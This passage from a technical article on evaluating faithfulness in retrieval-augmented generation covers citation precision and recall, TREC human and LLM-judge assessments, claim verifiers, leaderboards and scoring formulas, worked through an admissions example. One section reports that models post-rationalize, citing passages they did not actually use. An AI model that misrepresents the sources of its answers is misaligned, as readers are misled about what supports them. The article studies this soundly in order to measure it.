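Ordinary search reduced groundedness by two to five percentage points and accuracy by 14 to 16. The models kept to the retrieved documents almost as closely as to the correct ones, but their answers had much less in common with the expert's.

The fall in accuracy probably overstates the harm. Several court decisions can support a sound answer to the same question. When experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found relevant documents that the automatic scoring had counted as wrong. An answer based on one of those documents may be legally sound and still differ from the reference.

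Accuracy was also only 58% to 63% when the models had the correct documents. The generated answers were long, averaging about 6,000 to 15,000 characters, and any claim the expert had no reason to include counted against them. A low score of this kind therefore doesn't establish that an answer is wrong, but it is a reason to read the answer.

Reference answers also take time and money to produce. Annotators needed two to three hours for a batch of eight questions, and Zhao and colleagues spent about 6,000 Canadian dollars on data collection and manual evaluation. The references need revising whenever the documents change, and they can't replace a check against the documents, since a correct answer may still be unsupported.

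A cheaper compromise is to have people label which retrieved passages are relevant, then credit only claims based on those passages. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collected such labels for more than 35,000 passages across 2,366 questions, or about 15 per question. None of the models tested scored above 60% for keeping strictly to the relevant passages. These labels show when an answer relies on an irrelevant passage, but not when the search missed a relevant document.

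### Citation precision and citation recall

If a system cites its sources, a reader will probably check a claim by opening the cited passage. Citation precision measures how well the citations support their sentences, and citation recall measures how much of the answer has such support. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the assessors, uses weighted versions of both. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, define them on a three-level scale. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the cited passage supports all of sentence *i*, 0.5 if it supports part of it, and 0 if it supports none of it or the sentence has no citation. With one citation checked per sentence,

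citation precision = Σ *s*ᵢ ÷ number of sentences with a citation

citation recall = Σ *s*ᵢ ÷ number of sentences

Suppose the admissions answer cites D1 for the IELTS sentence, D2 for the sentence about the 70% average, D3 for the sentence about the fee and refund, and nothing for the six weeks. D2 fully supports its sentence, which scores 1. D3 supports the fee but not the refund, and D1 supports the IELTS score only for most programmes, so those two sentences score 0.5 each. The total is 2, which gives a precision of 2/3, or 0.67, and a recall of 2/4, or 0.50.

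If the fee sentence cited D2 by mistake, precision would fall to 0.50 and recall to 0.38. The score against all retrieved passages would stay the same, because D3 is still among them, but an applicant who followed the link would find nothing about fees.

A system can easily raise its precision by citing less. If it kept only the citation to D2, its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.25. Citing trivial content also raises precision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer had citations for the word "novel" and the title, both already in the question, but none for "three months", the only information the reader wanted.

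### Human and automatic assessments at TREC

The 2025 edition of the TREC track asked for answers of up to 400 words to questions two or three sentences long. NIST's assessors and an LLM judge, GPT-OSS 120B, each scored citation support on 17 of the questions. They ranked the systems similarly overall, but the LLM judge scored almost every system higher. It gave the top system 0.95 for both precision and recall, compared with 0.84 from the assessors. An individual system's rank could also differ widely between the two. One system was 17th on citation recall according to the assessors (0.48) and sixth according to the judge (0.79).

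The system with the best citation scores, no-llm-refined, was the least informative of the 20 systems whose content people assessed in full. Its answers fully covered 6% of the points that assessors considered essential. The most informative system covered 39% of them, with a citation recall of 0.36. Citation scores therefore need to be paired with a measure of completeness, which requires human judgment about what the answer should contain.

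*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from NIST's assessors and GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. The labels matched for 56% of the pairs. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%, often because GPT-4o chose partial support where the assessors chose none. Agreement was 72% on a separate set of topics, where the assessors could see GPT-4o's label before deciding. It's unclear from that figure whether seeing the label helped the assessors correct their mistakes or merely swayed them.

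Thakur and colleagues had another person judge a sample of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the assessors. Where the assessors had worked without GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time, so GPT-4o may not be too lenient. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o's mistakes included accepting a passage as partial support because it had a similar theme.

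Both editions assessed only the first passage cited for each sentence, because judging them all would have cost too much. In 2024, systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. A sentence supported only by its second citation could therefore count as unsupported, which makes the results of little use for judging answers that combine several sources. For a smaller collection, assessing every citation on fewer questions seems better.

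### Citations the model adds afterwards

A passage can support a claim that the model did not derive from it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement.

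To look for post-rationalization, researchers took short statements that Command R+, a model trained for RAG, had given citations for in its answers. They pasted each one into a different document, usually as a fragment of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

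So the model often seems to attach citations by matching words. But the 57% rate is for planted text in one model and does not estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. A bare fragment also supports very little, so an ordinary citation check would reject many of these citations. The test gives only indirect evidence about correct citations that the model added afterwards.

Post-rationalized citations are hard to detect because the output looks the same whether or not the model drew its answer from the cited text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that finding them requires examining the model's internal computation. Training models by rewarding correct answers does not seem to reduce post-rationalization. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with their original models on four datasets, and found no detectable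 change in 11 of the 12 comparisons and a rise of three percentage points in the other. Such agents may also neglect the text they retrieve. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Zhou, Feng and colleagues had an LLM judge whether an agent's reasoning made proper use of its latest search results, and the best agent scored 0.586 on questions that required several searches.

A faithfulness score counts a claim as supported if D3 supports it, wherever the model got it. The origin matters when the documents change, because a model that has memorized a £60 fee may keep giving it after the university changes D3 to £75. A team can test for this by editing the fee in a copy of D3 and asking the question again.

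### Claims that the documents say nothing

An answer may state that the documents don't cover something, for example "The university's documents do not say how long decisions take." If the search missed D4, this claim is false even though it looks right against the retrieved passages, so it has to be checked against the whole collection. The narrower claim "The passages I found do not say how long decisions take" can be checked against the retrieved passages alone.

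A second search is the easiest way to test a claim of absence. Its query should be the subject of the claim, such as "decision time", rather than the applicant's original wording, which has already failed. One relevant passage refutes the claim. Finding none doesn't confirm it, since the second search may have missed the same document, so checking an important claim of absence requires reading every document.

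A verifier can check a claim against every passage in a small collection, but each additional passage is another chance for error. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts an unrelated passage as support once in 1,000 checks, and that its errors are independent. With ten retrieved passages, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. With 515 passages, the number of sources in the *hoBIT* collection, it is about 40%. With the 7,893 pieces of Mathur and colleagues' documents, a false acceptance is almost certain.

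A verifier that accepts a claim whenever any passage in a large collection seems to support it will accept many unsupported claims. First narrowing the collection to a few candidate passages reduces this risk. If the verifier reads the whole collection, it should report which passage it relied on so that a person can quickly check the match.

### Documents that contradict each other

Suppose D3 says the application fee is £60, but the collection also contains a notice, D5, which says "The application fee is £75." A verifier given only D3 will accept the claim "The fee is £60", even though D5 contradicts it.

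González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, look for such conflicts before anyone asks a question. An LLM reads each document and extracts facts as triples of an entity, an attribute and a value, along with the document's name. D3 yields (application fee, amount, £60) and D5 yields (application fee, amount, £75). The software converts the text to lower case, removes accents and groups the triples by entity and attribute. If two documents give different values for the same pair, it records a conflict and lists the documents responsible. The consistency of the collection is then

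1 − (pairs with a conflict ÷ all pairs)

In one test, the collection had five accurate documents and five copies with altered facts. The index held 882 pairs, 58 of them in conflict, so the score was 0.93. This score is misleadingly high for a collection in which half the documents contain deliberate errors, and the list of conflicts is much more useful.

The index can miss conflicts because the LLM does not extract every fact. When González and Díaz looked for 40 selected facts from the sound documents, the LLM had extracted 34, including only five of the nine history facts. The software also treats "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" as different entities, so it would not compare their values. It can report false conflicts when an attribute legitimately has several values or a triple leaves out a date. In an admissions collection, the entity should include the programme and year, as in "application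 fee for 2026 entry", or every annual change would appear as a conflict.

González and Díaz describe four cases in which the model gave the right value although the retrieved passages also contained a wrong one. In one case, the passages gave the height of the mountain Aconcagua as both 6,961 and 6,400 metres. All four answers would pass a comparison with a reference answer, so that check would not reveal the faulty document.

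When only one of the two documents supports a claim, the verdict should depend on whether the collection has a rule for which document takes precedence. If later notices replace earlier ones and D5 is the later document, the claim that the fee is £60 is contradicted. Without such a rule, neither "supported" nor "contradicted" fits. "According to D3, the fee is £60" passes Rashkin and colleagues' test, but "According to the university's documents, the fee is £60" does not.

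When documents disagree about a claim, the best verdict is a separate one, "conflicting", which does not count as supported. In the admissions example, one of the five claims would be supported, one conflicting and three unsupported. Recording whether the search step retrieved both documents also helps locate the fault. If it did, the model failed to mention a disagreement in the text it received; if it retrieved only D3, the fault lies in the search or the collection. An answer that says "One document gives the fee as £60 and another as £75" is supported, and the applicant who reads it knows to ask before paying.

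## Deciding whether the text supports a claim

A verifier compares a claim with the text it is being checked against. For example, it has to detect that the words "not refundable" in D3 contradict the claim "The fee is refunded if you withdraw within 14 days". The verifier can be an entailment model, which compares short texts in pairs; a small model trained to check claims against documents; or an LLM judge, which follows a written prompt. The choice affects the cost, how much text the verifier can process at once, and whether a reviewer gets anything besides a verdict.

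### Entailment models

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes match the verdicts supported, contradicted and baseless, and an NLI model gives a probability for each. Most NLI training data consists of single sentences, so the models do poorly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support in the document. An NLI model given the whole document and summary assigned a probability of 0.91 to entailment.

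SummaC compares sentences instead. For a document of *M* sentences and an answer of *N*, it runs the NLI model on all *M* × *N* pairs and puts the entailment probabilities in a matrix. The same example gives:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
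| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Maximum** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The maximum in each column is the strongest support that any document sentence gives to that column's summary sentence. SummaC averages these maxima, which gives 0.67 here and would give 0.985 without the third summary sentence. The maxima are more useful to a reviewer than the mean because they show which summary sentence lacks support and which document sentence comes closest to supporting it.

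A single high probability can be a mistake by the NLI model, so Laban and colleagues also built a version that uses every value in a column. It counts the values in each of 50 equal intervals and learns a weight for each interval. This version had a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six sets of summaries, five points above earlier methods. The advantage did not carry over to the ten newer and more varied datasets in *MiniCheck*, where the learned version scored 62.1% and the simple one, which uses the maximum and the mean, scored 67.9%.

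### Verifiers trained to check claims

Comparing single sentences fails when the support for a claim is spread over several of them. AlignScore, from 2023, compares each answer sentence with a longer piece of the source. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's developers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labelled pairs of texts converted from the data for seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and fact verification. AlignScore splits the source into pieces of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every answer sentence against every piece. It then takes each sentence's highest score and averages these scores over all the sentences, as SummaC does.

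More data of this kind does not necessarily teach a model to check every detail of a claim. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to create training examples in which one missing sentence changes the label. One method starts with a claim:

1. An LLM splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "The fee is £60", these could be "The fee is twice the price of a transcript" and "A transcript costs £30."
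3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences, which becomes a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If a check confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the fact, this becomes an unsupported example.

The other method starts with a human-written document. GPT-4 summarises each third of it in one sentence, which becomes the claim. The software then deletes the sentences of that third one at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether the rest still supports each fact in the claim. Both methods produce pairs of similar documents with opposite labels, so a model can't learn the task just by counting shared words.

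The clearest evidence that these examples help is that further training on 14,000 of them raised the average balanced accuracy of AlignScore's model on the ten datasets from 70.4% to 72.7%. The model had already been trained on 4.7 million examples. The best model in the paper, MiniCheck-FT5, reached 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Newer verifiers have passed both of these 2024 scores. Because GPT-4 helped produce the labels, a verifier trained on them may apply a stricter or looser rule for support than the one a team has written down.

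Some trained verifiers mark unsupported words directly in the answer instead of judging individual claims. *LettuceDetect* (2025) does this with ModernBERT, a small model that accepts long inputs. A reviewer can see which words are suspect but not which passage, if any, contradicts them.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the text, the claim and a rule for what counts as support, and the model returns a verdict. RAGAS uses this method for its faithfulness score, with a separate verdict for each statement in the answer.

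RAGAS also has a metric called factual correctness, which a team could easily choose by mistake. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, explain that it splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims and compares the two sets, without using the documents. They also built a cheaper variant in which an LLM extracts the claims and an NLI model judges them, so a team doesn't have to use the same kind of model for both steps.

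The prompt has to state what counts as support. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) told their judge to use only the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, contradicted by it, broader than it, embellished, or wrong about a number or date. Small differences in wording matter too. Before publication, they noticed that their instructions to one model listed wrong names as grounds for rejection, while their instructions to the other did not. They corrected the prompt and reran the second model.

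A judge can also give one verdict on the whole answer. This takes a single call, but the judge may overlook a small error in a mostly sound text. This happened with the prompt from Jacovi and colleagues that caught fewer than 5% of ungrounded responses. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) found a similar weakness on news summaries. Their system, which they sell, checks the parts of a claim separately and combines the answers of three commercial models. It flagged 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of the three models, reading each summary whole, flagged 21. The full system correctly judged 15 summaries that this model got wrong, and eight of those corrections depended on checking one sentence at a time. The other seven may owe more to the extra models.

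### When the document is too long to read at once

Verifiers that can read only a limited amount of text need a rule for longer documents. The usual one splits document *d* into pieces *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, checks claim *c* against each piece and keeps the highest result:

*A*(*d*, *c*) = max over all pieces *k* of *A*(*d*ₖ, *c*)

Here *A* is 1 if the verifier accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. The claim passes if at least one piece supports it. *MiniCheck* applies the same rule to separate documents, assuming that each supported claim has a document that can support it alone.

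That assumption fails when a claim combines facts from different places. Suppose the admissions collection contains two more documents:

- D6: "Engineering applicants must take the mathematics test."
- D7: "The mathematics test is on 12 March."

The claim is "Engineering applicants must take a test on 12 March." D6 gives no date, and D7 doesn't specify who has to take the test. So *A*(D6, *c*) = 0 and *A*(D7, *c*) = 0, and the maximum is 0. A verifier given both documents together should return 1. Lowering the acceptance threshold doesn't fix this, because the verifier would then also accept claims that are only half supported.

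The rule can also accept a claim that the whole document contradicts. If one page reads "All applicants pay £60" and a later page exempts applicants from partner colleges, the first page alone supports "Applicants from partner colleges pay £60," so the maximum is 1 regardless of the later page.

Missed support seems to be the more common problem. When Godbole and Jia split long documents into 500-token pieces, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted claims about 6% less often than when it was given the whole documents. Overlapping pieces help only if the relevant sentences are close together. The simplest solution is to give the verifier all the retrieved passages in one input, if they fit.

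### Checking the pieces first, then the whole text

A verifier may miss details if it reads a long text in one pass, or connections between parts of the text if it reads only pieces. RT4CHART, a method by Yu and colleagues, splits an answer into self-contained claims and uses an LLM judge to check them against both the whole text and pieces of it.

In the local check, the judge compares each claim with overlapping pieces of the retrieved text, which by default are 25 sentences long and share ten sentences with the next piece. For each piece, the judge decides whether the claim is supported, contradicted or baseless. The software then labels the claim contradicted if any piece contradicts it, supported if at least one piece supports it and none contradicts it, and baseless otherwise. Unlike the maximum, this rule means a contradiction in one piece overrides support in another.

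In the global check, the judge reads the whole text and decides again. If the local verdict was "supported" or "contradicted", the prompt includes the relevant piece as a hint. If it was "baseless", the prompt includes no hint. Either way, the judge must find its evidence in the full text. It returns the sentences that support or contradict the claim, or none if the claim is baseless.

The free-trial example shows why the second check is needed. The claim about the seven-day extension depends on three of the policy's four sentences. The first limits the extension to the free-trial plan, the second limits eligibility to new users who verify their identity, and the fourth allows one extension of seven days. When the policy is split into pieces of two sentences, the first piece covers eligibility and the last covers the length of the extension, but none covers both, so all three local verdicts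 are "baseless". The global check combines the three sentences and changes the verdict to "supported".

Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART on 408 answers from RAGTruth++, a set with corrected human labels, and on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth-Enhance, which they relabelled. The results below are for finding answers with at least one unsupported claim. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain such a claim. Recall is the share of answers containing such a claim that the method flags, which is the true negative rate for whole answers. F1 combines precision and recall.

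| Method | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth++ F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.845 |
| GPT-4o mini, one direct prompt | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 | not reported |
| Vectara's commercial detector | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.681 |

The paper's headline result is an 83% improvement in F1 over the best competing detector, from 0.424 to 0.776. Most of that gain comes from using an LLM judge at all, since one direct prompt to the same model reached 0.727. The results on RAGTruth-Enhance may also favour methods based on LLMs, because Yu and colleagues used an LLM to find answers whose labels looked wrong and relabelled only those. But they checked 70 of the remaining answers and found more than 98% of the labels correct.

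RT4CHART's advantage is much larger at locating errors. On RAGTruth++, its F1 for marking the unsupported text within an answer was 0.404, compared with 0.081 for the direct prompt. It also seems to return better evidence for contradictions. For the contradictions each method correctly detected on RAGTruth-Enhance, Yu and colleagues compared the sentences it cited with those chosen by people. The F1 for overlap was 0.548 for RT4CHART and 0.357 for the direct prompt, though these figures are only roughly comparable because the two methods detected different sets of contradictions. Neither score is high enough to rely on, so a reviewer has to read the cited sentences before accepting the verdict.

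The global check raised F1 on RAGTruth++ from 0.740 to 0.776 but did not change it on RAGTruth-Enhance. Recall rose from 0.655 to 0.718 on RAGTruth++ and from 0.881 to 0.920 on RAGTruth-Enhance, while precision fell slightly on both. For whole answers, then, the main effect was to catch errors that the local check had accepted. Yu and colleagues attribute the F1 gain to evidence spread over several pieces. But if the global check had mainly accepted supported claims that the local check had rejected, like the one about the extension, it would have flagged fewer sound answers and precision would have risen.

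F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance was 0.74 to 0.78 with pieces of 15 sentences and 0.83 to 0.84 with pieces of 25 or 35. Replacing the judge, GPT-4o mini, with GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, raised F1 on RAGTruth++ to 0.887 but lowered it on RAGTruth-Enhance to 0.795, because the new judge flagged more answers, including more sound ones.

RT4CHART can miss a change in certainty, for example when an answer turns a hedged statement into a firm one. This is a serious weakness for admissions rules, where words like "most" and "normally" matter a lot. RT4CHART also tends to flag sound answers when the retrieved text is repetitive or contradicts itself.

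### How current verifiers compare

LLM-AggreFact is the main public comparison of verifiers. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten datasets, and an eleventh, RAGTruth, was added later. Each item has a claim, one or more documents, and a human label of supported or unsupported. The unsupported label covers both contradicted and baseless claims. The sources range from news and meeting summaries to Wikipedia statements and answers from search engines. The benchmark's leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets. Thresholds may not be tuned for individual datasets, although the maintainers recommend trying this in practice.

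When the leaderboard opened in 2024, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was in first place. Its average was 77.4% in October 2025, when *HalluGuard* (2025) listed Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, at 77.6%. By November 2026 decision models had taken over the top places. A decision model answers a question by choosing from a fixed list of options and giving a probability, without writing any text. Hobbs and Hinson recorded these published scores on 15 November 2026:

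| Verifier | Company | Average | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% | 87.3% | 59.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% | 89.0% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% | 87.0% | 59.9% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% | 89.2% | 60.2% |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 77.8% | 88.9% | 60.1% |

Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.51% for GauntletScore, just above nimble-v4-max's 79.45%, which is based on the published dataset scores. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two are tied. The interval also covers the scores of the top five published verifiers, so their order in the table is weak evidence of which is best.

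Much of this uncertainty comes from the averaging, which gives each of the eleven datasets equal weight even though RAGTruth supplies 16,371 of the 29,320 test claims and WiCE, a set of Wikipedia statements, supplies only 358. Only 57 of the news summaries in AggreFact-CNN are unsupported. A different verdict on one of them changes the true negative rate for that dataset by 1.75 percentage points, its balanced accuracy by 0.88 and the overall average by 0.08. That change can reverse the order of GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max.

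Progress has also been uneven. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the leading verifiers now score between 59.0% and 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The verifiers may share a weakness, or the labels may be unreliable. RAGTruth has a known problem with its labels. Yu and colleagues found at least one unsupported statement in each of 676 answers that the original annotators had left unmarked. A verifier that finds such an error loses points under the original labels.

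For someone building a RAG system, the RAGTruth column is more relevant than the average, but neither replaces a test on the system's own documents. The test labels have been public for years and may be in any of these models' training data. Verifiers with similar scores can also disagree about many individual claims.

### Adding a medical knowledge graph

A verifier for medical answers can use evidence beyond the retrieved passages, such as a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph is a database of relations between drugs, diseases and other entities, such as which drugs interact with each other. The verifier estimates how well the passages support a claim, checks whether the claim agrees with the graph, and combines the two results.

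The graph can catch dangerous errors that the passages would not reveal. If an outdated leaflet states that two drugs are safe together, an answer that repeats this is faithful to the leaflet, but the graph may list a harmful interaction. The graph can also confirm a correct medical claim when the search missed the relevant article.

That second benefit is a fault when the goal is to measure support by the documents. Suppose an answer warns about an interaction that none of the passages mentions. The verifier scores the claim 0.1 for support from the passages and 0.95 for agreement with the graph. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.525, so the unsupported claim passes a threshold of 0.5. With the outdated leaflet, the graph would lower the score of a claim that the documents do support. The combined score mixes faithfulness with medical accuracy, so a change in it could come from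 either.

A hospital has good reason to want both kinds of information, and it can get them by reporting two verdicts for each claim, one based on the passages and one on the graph. If the passages support a claim but the graph contradicts it, that suggests a problem in the documents. If only the graph supports a claim, the model went beyond its sources or the search missed something. A hospital that considers the graph an authoritative source can add it to the document collection, as long as the system also searches the graph when writing answers.

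### Choosing a verifier

| | Entailment model | Trained verifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per pair, but the number of pairs grows quickly | Low | High |
| Document length | Usually one sentence at a time | Pieces of a few hundred words, or more in newer models | Usually all retrieved passages together |
| Language | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data | Many languages, with accuracy to be tested |
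| Explanation | The closest document sentence | Usually only a score | A quotation and a reason, if the prompt asks for them |

A smaller model can cost more to run than a larger one. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.85 with the simple version of SummaC and $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5, whose model is more than ten times larger. SummaC cost more because it has to run its model on every pair of sentences. GPT-4 cost $107 for the same claims.

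Current prices differ just as widely, but they may matter less than the time staff spend on flagged claims. Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to the decision model Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and GPT-6 Astra about $8.93. Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra 14%. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra also rejected more of the 297 supported claims, 79 compared with Jev's 54.

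Suppose an admissions office checks 5,000 claims a week, 500 of them unsupported. At these rates, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $44 more than Jev and catch about 45 more unsupported claims. It would also flag about 380 more supported claims, which would take staff nearly 13 hours to review at two minutes each. The rates come from a small, mixed sample, so an office would need to measure its own, but the model's price is unlikely to be the largest cost.

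Do Rosario and Atef had the expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, recheck only the claims on which Jev was least confident. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, but the combination still accepted 19% of the unsupported claims. Rechecking the same share of claims, chosen at random, worked about as well, so there is little evidence that Jev's confidence identified the claims it got wrong.

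There is little evidence for languages other than English. The training data for *MiniCheck* is entirely in English, and Yu and colleagues tested RT4CHART only on English answers. For a collection in another language, an LLM judge is the easiest option to start with, but a team should label a sample of claims in that language before relying on the judge.

For a small collection such as the admissions office's, an LLM judge that reads all the retrieved passages and gives a verdict on each claim is a reasonable first choice. A trained verifier or decision model makes more sense when the volume is high, the passages are short and nobody needs a reason for each verdict. If reviewers do need a reason, the judge should quote the sentences it relied on, and a text search can confirm they appear in the documents. If the search can't find a quotation, a person should check the verdict.

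## Combining the verdicts into a score, including for answers that decline or only partly answer

For the admissions answer, an accurate verifier returns five verdicts, two of them "supported". To compare systems, or to decide whether one is good enough to release, a team has to combine thousands of such verdicts into a few numbers. The common formulas differ in how much one unsupported claim lowers the score, and some of them give a perfect score to an answer that leaves out most of what the applicant asked.

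### Share of claims supported and all-or-nothing scores

The usual faithfulness score is the share of claims that the text supports. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, write it as

*F* = |*V*| ÷ |*S*|

where *S* is the set of statements that an LLM extracts from the answer, and *V* contains the statements that the LLM judges the retrieved passages to support. The admissions answer scores 2/5, or 0.40.

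An all-or-nothing score gives an answer 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. The score for a set of answers is the share that pass. The admissions answer gets 0, and it would still get 0 if the refund were its only fault. This scoring method matches the definition of a faithful answer and suits uses where one invented rule can do serious harm. But a team that halves the number of unsupported claims in its answers may see no change in its score if most answers still contain one.

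The share of supported claims can be averaged over many answers in two ways. Suppose one answer has 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and another has a single unsupported claim. Averaging the two answers' scores gives (0.95 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.48. Pooling the claims gives 19/21, or 0.90. The first method gives every question equal weight and the second gives more weight to long answers, so anyone who publishes a score should specify which method they used.

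The first method needs a rule for answers without claims. If "I can't find this in the documents" contains no claim to check, its score is 0 ÷ 0. A score of 1 would reward a system for declining every question, and a score of 0 would penalize a system for declining when it should. Pooling avoids the problem because such an answer adds nothing to either count, but then declining has no effect on the score.

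### How a verifier's errors add up

An all-or-nothing score based on separate claims is very sensitive to the verifier's mistakes. Let *t* be the verifier's true positive rate and *r* its true negative rate. If its errors are independent, an answer with *a* supported and *b* unsupported claims passes with probability

*t*ᵃ × (1 − *r*)ᵇ

A verifier that wrongly flags 3% of supported claims has a *t* of 0.97. For answers in which every claim is supported, this gives:

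| Claims in the answer | Probability of passing | Expected share of claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

Two systems that never make an unsupported claim could therefore score 0.86 and 0.54 because one writes longer answers. To pass 95% of fully supported 20-claim answers, the verifier must flag no more than about one supported claim in 400. Current verifiers seem far from that rate. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, GPT-6 Astra flagged 79 of 297 supported claims, although the claims in an ordinary answer are probably easier to judge than those in their benchmark sample.

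The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because claims in the same answer share passages and wording. If the verifier's wrong flags always fell on the same answers, 97% of the 20-claim answers would pass. If no answer received more than one wrong flag, only 40% would. The 0.54 estimate lies between these extremes. A team can measure its own pass rate by running the verifier on answers that people have confirmed are fully supported.

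Wrong flags can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 3% of supported ones. An answer with 19 supported claims and one invented claim passes with probability 0.97¹⁹ × 0.20, or 0.11, so the verifier rejects it 89% of the time. In 9% of cases, the verifier misses the invented claim but flags at least one supported claim. The rejection is correct, but a reviewer who follows the flag will check the wrong sentence.

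The share of claims is safer for tracking a system from week to week because it changes little with answer length. An all-or-nothing figure is more trustworthy once people have reviewed the flagged claims and removed the false alarms.

### Counting what the answer leaves out

If the system had replied only "The fee is £60", it would have scored 1.00 on both measures, although the applicant also asked about entry requirements. Measuring omissions takes a list of required facts, which usually comes from an expert or a reference answer:

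recall = required facts that the answer states ÷ all required facts

Suppose the list for the admissions question has four facts: most programmes require IELTS 6.5, a 70% average is above the normal threshold, the fee is £60, and the fee is not refundable. The original answer states the second and third, so its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. With *P* as the share of claims supported and *R* as recall, F1 combines them:

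F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

For the admissions answer, F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44. F1 is low whenever either part is low, so a system can't raise it much by saying very little or by saying everything. But it doesn't distinguish between leaving facts out and inventing them. An answer that states only two of the four facts has a *P* of 1.00 and an *R* of 0.50, while one that states all four and adds four invented claims has a *P* of 0.50 and an *R* of 1.00. Both have an F1 of 0.67, though the first would leave an applicant with another question to ask and the second could cost them money.

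*RagChecker*, by Ru and colleagues, also computes an overall F1, with precision and recall both measured against the reference answer. It adds separate measures for the search and writing steps, which make it easier to find the cause of a low score.

| Step | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Claim recall | Reference claims that the retrieved passages support ÷ all reference claims |
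| Search | Context precision | Retrieved passages that support at least one reference claim ÷ all retrieved passages |
| Writing | Context utilization | Reference claims that the passages support and the answer states ÷ reference claims that the passages support |
| Writing | Faithfulness | Answer claims that the passages support ÷ all answer claims |
| Writing | Noise sensitivity | Answer claims that the passages support but the reference does not ÷ all answer claims |
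| Writing | Self-knowledge | Answer claims that the reference supports but the passages do not ÷ all answer claims |
| Writing | Hallucination | Answer claims that neither supports ÷ all answer claims |

Noise sensitivity has two versions, one for claims from relevant passages and one for claims from irrelevant ones. Faithfulness, self-knowledge and hallucination always add up to 1, because self-knowledge and hallucination divide the unsupported claims between them. If answers must rest on the documents, both kinds of unsupported claim count as failures.

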